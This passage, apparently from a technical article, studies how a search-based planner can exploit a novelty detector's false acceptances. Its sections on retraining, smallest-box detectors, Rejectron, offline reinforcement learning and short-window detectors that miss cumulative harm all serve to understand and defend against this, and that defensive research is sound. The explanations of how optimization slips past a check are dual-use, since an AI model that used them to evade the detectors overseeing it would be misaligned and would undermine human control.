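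Certifying every possible starting point in this way isn't practical. If each certificate covers a region that allows each of 3,072 pixel values to move by 1% in either direction, covering the space of possible images would take at least 10^5,219 certificates.

### Retraining on the failures

Engineers might try to stop the planner from finding more false acceptances by adding each one to the training data as an outlier. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune tested this idea on classifiers in their 2015 paper *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their evolutionary algorithm repeatedly mutated images and kept the ones that most increased the network's confidence. It produced patterns that people couldn't recognize but the networks labelled as familiar objects with high confidence.

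They then added these images to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network and ran the search again. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the search still found meaningless images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. It continued to find such images after fifteen rounds of retraining, even though the extra class had grown to a quarter of the training data.

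Retraining worked much better on ImageNet photographs. After one round, the median confidence the search achieved fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network had apparently learned what images from this generator have in common. It also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of generator in the extra class, although it had never seen pictures like them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from simple digits. But an attacker could switch to a generator whose images don't share those traits.

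Sehwag and colleagues got a similar result by retraining on outliers that they altered adversarially during training. With 5,000 ImageNet photographs as the outliers, the attack's success rate on other ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. They found that training on one source of outliers could also improve robustness to outliers from other sources. However, they counted an attack as successful only if the network assigned the altered outlier to the attacker's target class. They did not count outliers accepted as some other class, so the false acceptance rate may have been higher than 7.4%.

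ATD and RODEO automate this loop with adversarial training, but the best average AUROC in the CIFAR-10 comparison was still 69.5%. Training a detector on its failures helps when they share something it can learn to recognize, but helps less when each new failure is different, as with the poisons in the burrito problem.

### Training-set size

These studies compare attacks, training methods and sources of outliers, but they rarely vary the number of normal examples. For example, in Mirzaei and colleagues' single-class tests on CIFAR-10, the AUROC under attack rose from 15.2% to 69.3% when ImageNet photographs replaced random noise as the training outliers. The normal images stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't show whether ten times as many of them would have helped.

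The attacks are therefore better evidence of how fragile detectors are than of how much data a robust one would need. A false acceptance might come from too few normal examples, unsuitable outliers or a training method that can't find the right boundary. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same detector on increasing amounts of data and measure its false acceptances under an attack of fixed strength.

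## Can a detector be built that no amount of search defeats?

A planner can only find false acceptances that exist, so no amount of search defeats a detector that never accepts wrongly. An engineer can build such a detector from normal examples alone if the normal region has a suitable shape and the engineer knows what kind of shape it is.

### The smallest box

The simplest suitable shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Each feature has its own normal range, and an input is normal if every feature is within its range. The detector accepts any input inside the smallest box that contains all the normal examples. UT Austin's *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* (2005) notes that this box always lies inside the true one, so the detector rejects every abnormal input.

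The detector can still reject normal inputs that fall between its own box and the true one. More data narrows that gap. With d features, the box has 2d faces, and the following argument limits the false rejection rate to ε:

1. Starting from each face of the true box, measure inwards until the strip holds a share ε/(2d) of the normal inputs.
2. If every strip contains a training example, the smallest box reaches into all of them. Any normal input it rejects must then lie in one of the strips, which together hold at most a share ε.
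3. All n examples miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/(2d))^n, which is at most exp(−nε/(2d)).
4. The chance that any strip is empty is therefore at most 2d·exp(−nε/(2d)).

This falls to δ or below when

n ≥ (2d/ε) · ln(2d/δ).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 2,400 normal examples are enough for ten features and about 15,200 for 50. For the general shapes considered earlier, halving the error at the boundary multiplied the data needed by a factor that doubled with each additional feature. Here the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

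### Other shapes

The same method works for any class of regions that is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of regions in the class is also in the class. The detector accepts the overlap of all regions in the class that contain every normal example. The true region is one of these, so the overlap can't extend beyond it. If the class has finite VC dimension, the standard bounds for the realizable case limit the false rejection rate.

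For example, a machine with 20 switches might be safe whenever certain switches are on, regardless of the others. The engineer doesn't know which switches matter, so the detector requires every switch that was on in all the normal examples. Those include all the switches that matter, so the detector never accepts an unsafe setting. Any extra required switches cause false rejections, but (d/ε)·ln(d/δ) examples are enough to make these rare, by an argument like the one for boxes. For 20 switches, this is again about 2,400.

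Balls are not closed under intersection, because two balls overlap in a lens. An engineer who knows only that the normal region is a ball could still accept the inputs that lie in every ball containing all the examples. These inputs form the convex hull of the examples, the region inside a tight wrapping around them. Accepting only this region produces no false acceptances, but with many features the detector is almost useless. Suppose normal inputs have 50 independent Gaussian features, and the true ball is large enough to hold nearly all such inputs. A new input can lie in the convex hull only if some example extends at least as far in the same direction. For a typical new input, only about one example in a trillion does, so a detector trained on a million examples would reject almost every normal input.

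### Bad records and wrong shapes

The guarantee for boxes depends on clean data. If one faulty record of 90 degrees gets into the pump's normal examples, the smallest interval around them runs from 41 to 90, and a controller that picks the highest accepted temperature will choose 90.

A larger data set is more likely to contain a bad record. If one record in a thousand is bad, a set of 2,400 has a 91% chance of containing at least one.

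An engineer who knows that at most k records are bad can protect the detector by dropping the k highest and k lowest values of each feature. At least one of the k + 1 highest values is genuine, so the new upper limit can't exceed the true one. The same applies to the lower limit. In the example with ten features, protecting against one bad record raises the requirement from 2,400 examples to about 3,300. This stops working if the share of bad records is above ε/(2d), which is 1 in 400 here, because the detector would have to discard about as many records as each strip contains.

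If the true region isn't a box, as when the pump also has a healthy idle state, no amount of data restores the guarantee. The error can be much larger with more features. If the true region is a ball in ten dimensions, the smallest box around it has about 400 times its volume, and a planner can choose a corner more than three times as far from the centre as any normal input. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania also point out that the method for learning rectangles assumes a great deal about the region's shape, even though it assumes nothing about how the data are distributed.

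### Ruling out both errors

The smallest-box detector never accepts wrongly because it rejects every uncertain input. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set a stricter requirement. Their learner answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and every yes or no must be correct. It must also be useful, which means that with high probability it rarely answers "I don't know". In their example, where the learner must identify dependents for tax purposes, it may answer "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, but it may not misclassify her.

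The learner keeps every rule that fits the examples and answers only when all of them agree. If the class contains K rules, about (K/ε)·ln(K/δ) examples are enough to eliminate, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that disagrees with the true one on more than a share ε/K of inputs. Rivest and Sloan keep K manageable by having a teacher break a complicated rule into simple steps and teach them one at a time.

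This approach fails for boxes. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles under Rivest and Sloan's requirement. To see why, suppose the pump has one healthy range for temperature and another for pressure. Half of the labelled readings are healthy. In the other half, both measurements are too high, and the readings lie on a line where pressure falls as temperature rises.

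Each earlier failure on the line has either a higher temperature or a higher pressure than a new one. Some rectangle therefore contains the new failure and all the healthy readings but none of the earlier failures. The learner can't rule out that rectangle, so it has to answer "I don't know" to every new failure, even after a million examples, while the smallest-box detector correctly rejects all of these failures.

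Kivinen also proved that rules like the one for the switches, known as monotone monomials, require more than a polynomial number of examples. With 20 switches, 184,756 settings have exactly ten on. For each of these settings, some rule accepts it and rejects all the others, so learning that the others are unsafe doesn't help the learner classify that one. If the abnormal examples are random settings of this kind, the learner may have to see nearly all of them before it can usually answer "no". With 100 switches, about 10^29 settings have exactly half the switches on. Kivinen found that the number of examples needed remains high even when all inputs are equally likely.

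Kalai, Kanade and Mansour (2009) point out in *Reliable Agnostic Learning* that applications differ in which errors they must avoid. A spam filter mainly needs to avoid blocking legitimate messages, while a diagnostic system may do better to abstain than to make either kind of error. A novelty detector that guards against a planner mainly needs to avoid false acceptances, so it can use the smallest box and avoid the obstacle Kivinen found.

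### Any test inputs at all

Many useful classes are not closed under intersection. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension, as long as the true rule belongs to it. The learner and its adversary act in this order:

1. The learner fits a rule h to n labelled training examples from a distribution P.
2. The adversary, who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, submits a batch of n test inputs of any kind.
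3. The learner examines the batch, without labels, and decides where to abstain. It uses h everywhere else.

An engineer can treat abstentions as rejections. The aim is to make few errors on the batch while abstaining on few ordinary inputs from P. No learner can be guaranteed to abstain on only a few of the adversary's inputs, because abstaining on all of them may be correct. But if the density ratio of the test inputs to P is at most Λ, the abstention rate on test inputs is at most Λ times the rate on ordinary inputs.

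Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron:

1. Choose a rule h that fits all the training examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most remaining test inputs.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain on every input where they disagree and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

For example, suppose the pump's training data contain healthy readings up to 63 degrees and failures from 70 degrees up. The learner might choose an h that accepts everything from 41 to 69. A controller that exploits this submits 69 degrees for 300 of the 1,000 settings in a batch. The interval from 41 to 63 fits the training data equally well but excludes all 300 settings, which h accepts, so Rejectron abstains on everything between 63 and 69.

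The error bound holds because the true rule also fits the training data, so it is always a candidate for c. When Rejectron stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, so h is wrong on at most that share.

The bound on abstentions comes from counting rounds. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and about 1/ε rules are enough to describe the region where the learner abstains. Because this region has such a simple description and contains no training examples, with high probability it holds at most a share of about d/(nε) of the ordinary inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

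Making the two rates equal gives an error of about √(d/n), compared with about d/n in the passive setting. For d = 10 and a target of 1%, this means about 100,000 training examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With constants and logarithms included, the theorem requires about 4.6 million training examples and a batch of the same size. Accepting a 10% abstention rate reduces the number of examples needed to a tenth, again ignoring logarithms.

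### Why it takes so many examples

No learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate for every class. The proof uses a case like this one. A machine has 800,000 settings, all equally common in the training data, and ten of them are harmful. The planner uses only 2,828 of them, including all ten harmful ones. The learner is given the list of settings the planner uses, but not which ones are harmful.

After 100,000 training examples, the learner has seen about 12% of the settings. About 2,500 of the planner's settings remain unseen, including about nine harmful ones, and nothing distinguishes those nine from the rest. The learner can either abstain on all 2,500, and so abstain on about 0.3% of ordinary inputs, or accept them and be wrong on about 0.3% of the planner's inputs. In the passive case, a detector that accepted everything would be wrong once in 80,000 inputs.

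More unlabelled test inputs wouldn't help here, since the learner already knows which settings the planner uses. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a large training set can't make up for a small batch. Both need on the order of d/ε² inputs.

### Why the learner needs the batch

If the learner has to decide where to abstain before it sees any test inputs, the adversary can look for a single error and submit it over and over. The learner could try to prevent this by abstaining wherever it might be wrong, but that can mean abstaining almost everywhere.

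Suppose the healthy temperatures form an unknown and possibly very narrow interval, and all 10,000 training readings are failures. The healthy interval could lie in any of the 10,001 gaps between and beyond those readings. Without the batch, the learner must either abstain in every gap or risk the adversary putting all its inputs in a gap where the learner is wrong.

Now suppose the learner sees a batch of 10,000 test readings. It abstains in any gap that contains more than 100 of them and answers "failure" everywhere else. The healthy interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1% of the batch. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 readings each, and together these gaps cover about 1% of ordinary inputs, or somewhat more if the adversary chooses the widest gaps.

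Some systems can collect a batch of inputs before running the detector. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website might classify images immediately, then run the detector once a day and send suspicious groups to a person. Waiting is less useful for a controller that can damage a pump within minutes.

### What the guarantee allows

Unlike the 2026 theorems on robust learning, Rejectron's guarantee limits false acceptances even if every training example is normal. It also doesn't assume a limit on how much an input can be perturbed.

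However, the guarantee limits only the share of errors in a batch, and one error may be enough for a planner to defeat the detector. Suppose ε is 1% and the controller submits 69 degrees for only eight of the 1,000 settings. The disagreement is then 0.8% of the batch, so Rejectron may stop without abstaining on those eight, and in that case the pump runs at 69 degrees eight times. In a batch of 100,000, the same ε allows 1,000 errors. If a planner submits its candidates as the batch and carries out the accepted candidate with the highest score, that candidate could be one of the errors.

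Larger batches allow a lower error rate, but the number of errors the bound allows still grows roughly as √(dn). With a batch of one input, Rejectron makes no errors, but it abstains whenever any rule that fits the data disagrees with h. Rivest and Sloan's learner does essentially the same, so Kivinen's results apply here too.

### When no rule fits perfectly

The guarantee also assumes that some rule in the class is right about every input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule is wrong on up to a fraction η of both training and test inputs, then for some classes no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below √(η/8), however much data it has.

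Suppose 100 equally common settings together make up 1% of the training inputs. All are labelled "safe", but one is actually harmful. The rule that marks only that setting as harmful disagrees with just 0.01% of the training labels. If a planner chooses among the 100 settings at random, the learner can abstain on all of them, and therefore on 1% of ordinary inputs, or accept them all and be wrong on 1% of the planner's choices. That error rate is a hundred times what it would be on ordinary inputs, because the planner chooses only from these rare settings.

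To handle imperfect data, Rejectron lets c disagree with h on a few training examples, at a penalty. With η at 0.01%, the proved upper limits are about 2.8% for errors and 5.7% for abstentions, even with unlimited data. Both limits are much higher than η, but they rise gradually as the labels get worse, whereas one bad record can ruin the smallest box.

Random labelling mistakes are less of a problem. If each label is more likely to be right than wrong, the learner can use extra examples to correct the labels before it runs Rejectron. The proof requires on the order of d·n² extra examples, which is at least 100 billion for d = 10 and n = 100,000.

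### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on eight lower-case handwritten letters, with 7,000 training images of each. For the attack, they made 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified image of each letter, slightly changing a single pixel in each copy. They mixed these 24,000 copies with 24,000 ordinary letters to form a test batch. In another batch, they replaced the copies with capital letters.

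They trained an extra classifier to tell training images from test images and abstained on images that clearly came from the test batch. With a suitable threshold, this kept the error rate and the abstention rate on ordinary letters low for both batches. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides when to abstain without seeing the batch, had an error rate of 0.8% on the capitals but 76.8% under attack.

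Thousands of near-copies of the same eight images form dense clusters, so this attack is unusually easy to spot in a batch. A planner that submitted many different errors, each only once, would be a harder test of the simplified method.

### The cost of computation

Step 2 of Rejectron can take a lot of computation. Finding the best c is equivalent to finding the rule that best fits data with arbitrary labelling mistakes, which for many classes is much harder than fitting clean data. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that solving an easier problem, in which the mistakes affect only one of the two labels, is enough. It also shows that any efficient method with this kind of guarantee would solve the easier problem too, so the requirement can't be weakened further.

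Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains an ordinary classifier and separates the inputs that classifier accepts from those it rejects. Within each group, the algorithm trains more classifiers to recognize inputs that clearly come from the test batch, and abstains on those inputs.

An example shows why the algorithm needs separate groups. Suppose every rule in the class is a line through the origin, with one label on each side. The training inputs are a point u and its opposite, −u, and the test batch adds another point v and its opposite, −v. Any line through the origin puts opposite points on different sides, so no rule can separate u and −u from v and −v. After the algorithm splits the inputs into two groups, each contains one training point and one new point, which a line can separate.

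Some classes of rules are easy to learn even when the test inputs are arbitrary. A parity rule, for example, depends on whether some unknown group of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The answers for any two inputs determine the answer for their bitwise XOR, so the learner abstains only on inputs that it can't build by XORing its training examples.

Conjunctions, such as the rule for the switches, are probably harder. Kalai and Kanade show that an efficient method for learning them with arbitrary test inputs would also solve the problem of learning rules made of several conjunctions joined by "or", which had been open since 1984. Conjunctions are trivial to learn from positive examples alone, and the resulting detector never wrongly accepts an input, but the difficulty arises when the learner must also avoid abstaining too often on ordinary abnormal inputs.

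### One input at a time

Many detectors have to judge each input as it arrives. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner whose inputs are chosen one at a time by an adversary. The learner must always answer correctly or say "I don't know", after which it is told the answer. The aim is to limit how often it says "I don't know". The limit must hold for every sequence of inputs, so it covers a planner that adapts to the learner's earlier answers. The alignment article *Reliable prediction* considers this kind of learning for a system that should predict human answers only when it can do so reliably, and ask for training data otherwise.

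If the class has K rules, the learner can answer whenever all the remaining rules agree. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one rule, so the learner says it at most K − 1 times. In an example from Li and colleagues, one customer of a bar starts fights, another always prevents them, and the learner must predict whether a given group will fight. Twenty customers can form over a million groups but only 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times.

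The approach also works for some infinite classes. Suppose a road's cost is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. Given the costs of roads with features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), a learner can subtract the second from the first to get the cost of a road with features (0, 1, 1). It outputs "I don't know" only when it can't calculate a road's cost from earlier ones, which happens at most d times. If the observed costs are noisy, the bound rises to about d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms, which is about 10 million for ten features and an accuracy ε of 0.1.

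Intervals are impossible to learn in this setting. As in online learning without a density cap, the adversary can keep choosing pump temperatures from the gap between known safe and known unsafe readings, and the learner must output "I don't know" every time. Limiting the controller to 1,000 settings makes learning possible but slow, because a controller that raises the temperature one setting at a time can force an "I don't know" at almost every step.

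A detector that accepts only readings within the smallest interval around the known healthy ones also answers immediately, and it still never accepts an unhealthy reading. But an adversary can submit a series of healthy readings, each just outside the range so far, and the detector will reject every one. The proof that about 2,400 examples are enough for ten features doesn't rule this out, because its limit on false rejections holds only if normal inputs keep coming from the training distribution.

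Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often the learner says "I don't know". With k mistakes allowed, it says so at most (k + 1)·K^(1/(k+1)) times, and for one mistake they improve this to about √(2K). If the pump's safe limit could be any of 1,000 settings, allowing one mistake reduces the number from 999 to about 45, and allowing two reduces it to 30, but each mistake could break the pump. The problem is equivalent to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, where having more eggs to break means fewer drops.

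## What happens when the inputs are plans?

A plan is a sequence of actions, and a planner usually uses a model learned from past records to predict where each action will lead. In offline reinforcement learning, the planner has only those records and must choose a policy (a rule for picking an action in each state) without trying anything out first. This suits hospitals and factories, where experiments can be dangerous.

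The learned model is accurate only for state–action pairs similar to those in the records, such as opening a certain valve when the pump is at 60 degrees. A planner compares many policies by their predicted results, so it tends to choose one whose results the model overestimates. Much of the research therefore adds a novelty detector, which steers the planner away from unfamiliar pairs, although these aren't necessarily harmful.

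### Penalizing unfamiliar steps

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) describe planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack by the planner on its own model. They trained a neural network on about 500,000 steps from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They then searched for a 30-hour plan of valve settings, divided into 300 steps, that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour as quickly as possible. After 10,000 rounds of refinement, the plan changed the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the pressure went over its limit, which the network had not predicted.

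They then added a penalty for unfamiliar steps, using a denoising autoencoder. This network learns to remove random noise from short windows of past operation, here five steps long. It should leave a familiar window almost unchanged and alter an unfamiliar one more. The planner maximizes

predicted return − α · Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²,

where x is a window of the plan, g(x) is the network's corrected version, and α sets the weight of the penalty. With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much sooner than with a controller designed by engineers.

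Boney and colleagues also tested the penalty on a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. When the planner sampled random plans and concentrated on the best ones, the penalty raised the average return from 10,955 to 12,967, though returns varied by about 3,000 between runs. A more efficient search, which follows the model's gradients, failed completely without the penalty but returned 12,796 with it. On a simple balancing task with one control, the penalty made no noticeable difference.

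A planner might also exploit errors in the autoencoder. Boney and colleagues argue that it won't, because the autoencoder learns the slope of the log density directly. In theory, the best denoiser moves an input by an amount proportional to that slope:

g(x) − x = σ² · ∇ log p(x),

where σ is the size of the noise and p is the density of the noisy data. But the slope is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at a peak. Suppose the pump's readings cluster around an idle state at 20 degrees and a running state at 52, and the density is lowest at 30. An ideal denoiser leaves 30 unchanged, so the penalty there is zero even though a reading of 30 means trouble.

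The penalty also discourages exploration. When the runner collected its own data between rounds of training, it learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten.

### A detector inside the planner's model

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a strict limit instead of a gradual penalty:

1. Learn a model that predicts the next state for each state–action pair.
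2. Mark a pair as known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within α of the truth, and as unknown otherwise. The error here is the total variation distance, the largest mistake in the probability of any event.
3. Alter the model so that every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which has no exit and gives the worst possible reward at every step.
4. Find the best policy in the altered model.

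The planner can then search the altered model as hard as it likes. If R is the largest reward per step and rewards t steps ahead count for γ^t as much as immediate ones, the altered model overrates a policy by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²,

leaving out a term for errors about the starting state. This holds for all policies at once, so it covers whichever one the planner chooses. With γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100R, and the bound is 19,800Rα. Keeping the overestimate below a tenth of the maximum therefore requires α to be about 0.0005. The detector must reject every pair for which the model's error could be larger than that.

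False rejections limit how good the chosen policy can be. If the best policy first uses an unknown pair at step T, the guarantee allows a further loss of 2R·γ^T/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this loss is 73% of the maximum value if T is 100 and 1.3% if T is 500.

Kidambi and colleagues' sample bound is proportional to 1/d_min², where d_min is the probability of the rarest pair in the recorded behaviour. The dependence is similar to that for rare patterns, where small patterns needed the most data. If the rarest pair has probability one in a thousand, 1/d_min² is one million, and the bound on the number of recorded runs is a multiple of that.

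In practice, nobody can guarantee a neural network's accuracy for each pair. Kidambi and colleagues instead trained four networks from different random starting points and marked a pair as unknown if the networks' predictions differed by more than a threshold. The four predictions can be close together and all be wrong, so the theorem doesn't cover this detector.

MOReL worked well on simulated robots. With datasets of a million steps, it had the best average result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, compared with 5 for the next-best method. Planning in the learned model without a detector often started well, but on three of the four robots the policy's real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement.

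MOReL's scores depended heavily on which policy produced the records. On the two-legged runner, it scored 6,028 with records from a partly trained policy and 2,698 with the same number of records from a random policy. On a four-legged robot, the scores were 3,663 and 1,001. More steps of random behaviour may add little if they seldom include what a good policy would do.

### Covering one good plan

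*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL, which divides pairs into known and unknown, with methods that subtract a penalty from each pair's estimated value. The penalty is larger for pairs with less data. This approach, called pessimism, leads to precise results about how much data a planner needs.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a single decision to illustrate how a planner can favor options with little data. One option always pays 1/2, and the others pay 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose the records contain many trials of the first option and one trial of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten paid 1 in its only trial. If so, a planner that picks the option with the highest recorded average will choose one that paid 1,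 although its true average is 1/4.

A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty from each option's average r̂(a). With K options and N(a) trials of option a, the penalty is

b(a) = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N(a))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within its penalty of the true value r(a). The planner picks the option â with the highest value of r̂ − b. For any other option a, it follows that

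r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a).

How much worse the planner does than a given option depends only on how many trials of that option the records contain. To do nearly as well as the best option, the planner needs good data on that option, but the data on all the others can be poor.

If the best option makes up a share 1/C of the N records, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound implies that

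N ≥ 4C · ln(2K/δ) / ε²

records are enough to come within ε of it, with probability 1 − 2δ. Suppose the pump has 100 possible settings with payoffs between 0 and 1, and the engineer wants to be within 0.1 of the best with 95% confidence. This takes about 36,000 records if a tenth of them use the best setting, and 360,000 if only a hundredth do. Increasing the number of settings from 100 to a million only doubles the requirement.

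Copying the most common choice can take even less data. If 80% of the records use the best option, 100 records reduce the expected shortfall below one in a billion. But this can fail when the right choice depends on the state, because the most common action may be wrong in some states. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that copying can then leave a shortfall that no amount of data removes.

### How the requirement grows for sequences

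For a sequence of decisions, C becomes the single-policy concentrability coefficient:

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where d*(s, a) is how often the best policy visits a state–action pair and μ(s, a) is how often the pair occurs in the records. This is a density ratio like the one used earlier to measure search pressure, but here it describes the policy the planner is trying to match, not the planner's own choice. Earlier theories required the records to cover every policy, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as often too restrictive in practice.

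Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found how the requirement grows when the learner can list all S states. For plans of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a pessimistic planner needs about

H⁴SC* / ε²

recorded steps to come within ε of the best total reward, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can improve on this growth rate. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same result as H³SC*/ε² complete runs.

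Suppose the pump's controller makes 24 hourly decisions a day, the state is one of 100 temperature bands, and C* is 10. Coming within 10% of the maximum total reward takes about 2.4 million days of records. If the operators already follow the best policy, C* is 1 and this falls to about 240,000 days. Doubling the number of decisions per run doubles the number of runs needed for the same relative accuracy.

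These figures are a better guide to how the data requirement grows than to how large it is. For the version of the theorem with discounted rewards, Li and colleagues prove that about 3 million times the formula's value is enough data and that about 1/25,000 of that value is too little.

The guarantees also apply to average reward, so they allow a small chance of disaster. In the example with 100 settings, suppose that breaking the pump loses as much as 1,000 hours of output. The engineer then has to divide rewards by about 1,000 to fit them into the range from 0 to 1. An error of 0.1 hours of output becomes ε = 0.0001, and the number of records needed rises from 36,000 to 36 billion.

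Pessimistic planners also need data on what each recorded action achieved, which a novelty detector's normal examples may not include. They can also miss good options, because they avoid regions that the data covers poorly even when the true value there might be high (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### More steps, more chances

A detector that checks each step separately can have a low error rate and still be easy to exploit. Suppose the planner has ten options at every step, and each sequence of choices leads to a different situation. The detector accepts almost all harmless steps, but it also wrongly accepts one step in 10,000. A random five-step plan has about a 0.05% chance of containing such a step.

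A planner that can search all five-step plans has 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 different steps available. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector falsely accepts none of them is about one in 67,000. Ten-step plans raise the number of steps to about 11 billion. Holding the risk of a false acceptance to 5% would then take about 650 billion labelled trials, at 58 for each candidate, as in a blind search.

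The number grows so quickly because every history counts as a new situation. If the pump's behaviour depends only on its current temperature band, 100 bands and ten options make 1,000 different steps, however long the plan is, and the chance that the detector falsely accepts any of them is 9.5%. Similarly, the bound for listed states grows only polynomially with H because data about a state is useful whichever sequence of actions led to it.

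### Exponential lower bounds

Most real problems have too many states to list, so the learner has to generalize from features. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that this can fail badly even under two favourable assumptions: the expected future reward of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and the records cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible.

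With a single step, these assumptions make the problem ordinary linear regression, which needs a number of examples polynomial in d. With H steps, any method needs on the order of

(d/2)^H

samples to estimate a given policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. For 20 features and ten steps, that is about 10 billion. The learner estimates the value of each step from its estimate for the next one, and the errors can multiply at every step.

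Finding a good policy can be just as hard. Suppose the planner can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or enter one of these difficult problems. To choose well, it has to know whether the best policy for that problem is worth more than 0.5.

This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' polynomial bound. Wang and colleagues' hard problems have only two actions and a number of states proportional to d·H, so they would be easy if the records covered a good policy well. The records must therefore miss some important state–action pairs, even though they cover every direction in feature space. A novelty detector that checked only for unfamiliar directions would accept those pairs.

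*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves exponential lower bounds on the data needed for problems with discounted rewards and no fixed end. The bounds hold even if the learner observes exact rewards and transitions and has the best dataset anyone could choose in advance for that class of problems. A learner that can run its own experiments may need exponentially less data.

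Even data that covers the right pairs may not be enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies learning from data with good coverage, assuming only that the learner's class of functions contains the true values. The number of samples needed can still grow polynomially with the number of states, which is impractical when there are too many states to list.

### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar plan

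A plan can also be unfamiliar even when all its steps are familiar. Suppose starting a pumping station takes 20 steps, each with two options, and the start succeeds only if all 20 choices are right. The records come from operators who chose at random, and the only outcome recorded is whether each attempt succeeded. Every option appears in half the records, so C* is just 2, but the correct sequence appears only about once in a million attempts.

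*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that for problems like this with H steps, coming within 1/8 of the best success rate can take at least 2^(H−2) attempts. That is about 262,000 attempts for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40. If the records also showed whether each step was right, one attempt would reveal the correct sequence in this example.

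The exponential growth comes from the all-or-nothing outcome. When the outcome is a sum of rewards from separate steps, Ren and Xie show that the number of runs needed grows only as H⁴ if just the total is recorded, compared with the known H³ if each reward is recorded.

Detectors that check short windows can miss harmful combinations for the same reason. Suppose the pump's bearings can withstand two hours above 60 degrees but fail after six, and operators have always let the pump cool after two. The training data then includes pairs of consecutive hot hours, so a detector that checks two hours at a time accepts such pairs. A controller can therefore keep the pump hot all day without being flagged, because the detector never checks more than two of those hours together.

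A three-hour window would catch this plan, but other kinds of harm may build up more slowly. Checking whole days would mean learning which of the 2^24 (about 17 million) possible patterns of hot and cool hours are normal. Adding the number of hours since the pump last cooled as a feature takes much less data. A third hot hour in a row is then unfamiliar, so even a detector that checks one hour at a time will reject it. But the engineer has to know that the time since cooling matters.

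### Planning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) does not penalize unfamiliar steps. Its method, NEUBAY, keeps a probability distribution over models that could explain the records. It trains an agent that uses what it observes during a run to work out which model is right, with the goal of getting the highest average reward across those models. NEUBAY was competitive with leading conservative methods on two standard sets of benchmarks and beat the previous best results on seven datasets.

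NEUBAY simulates plans of several hundred steps, which seems surprising because errors can build up over long plans. Ni and colleagues found that long simulations were essential for preventing overestimates once they removed the penalties. In a simple example, their approach also does well on poor-quality data, where conservative methods fail.

This is good evidence that a planner can get high rewards without rejecting every unfamiliar step, but weaker evidence that the planner is safe. An agent that maximizes average reward across the plausible models may accept an action that is slightly better under 99% of them and disastrous under the rest, depending on how large the penalty for disaster is.

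### Designing molecules

Drug designers face a similar problem when a program searches for molecules that a learned model rates highly. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz et al., 2019) tests whether such programs exploit the model's errors. The researchers split a dataset in two and trained a model on the first part to predict whether a molecule would be active against a given protein. A generator then searched for molecules that this model scored highly. Two control models, one trained on each part of the data, scored the same molecules but did not guide the search.

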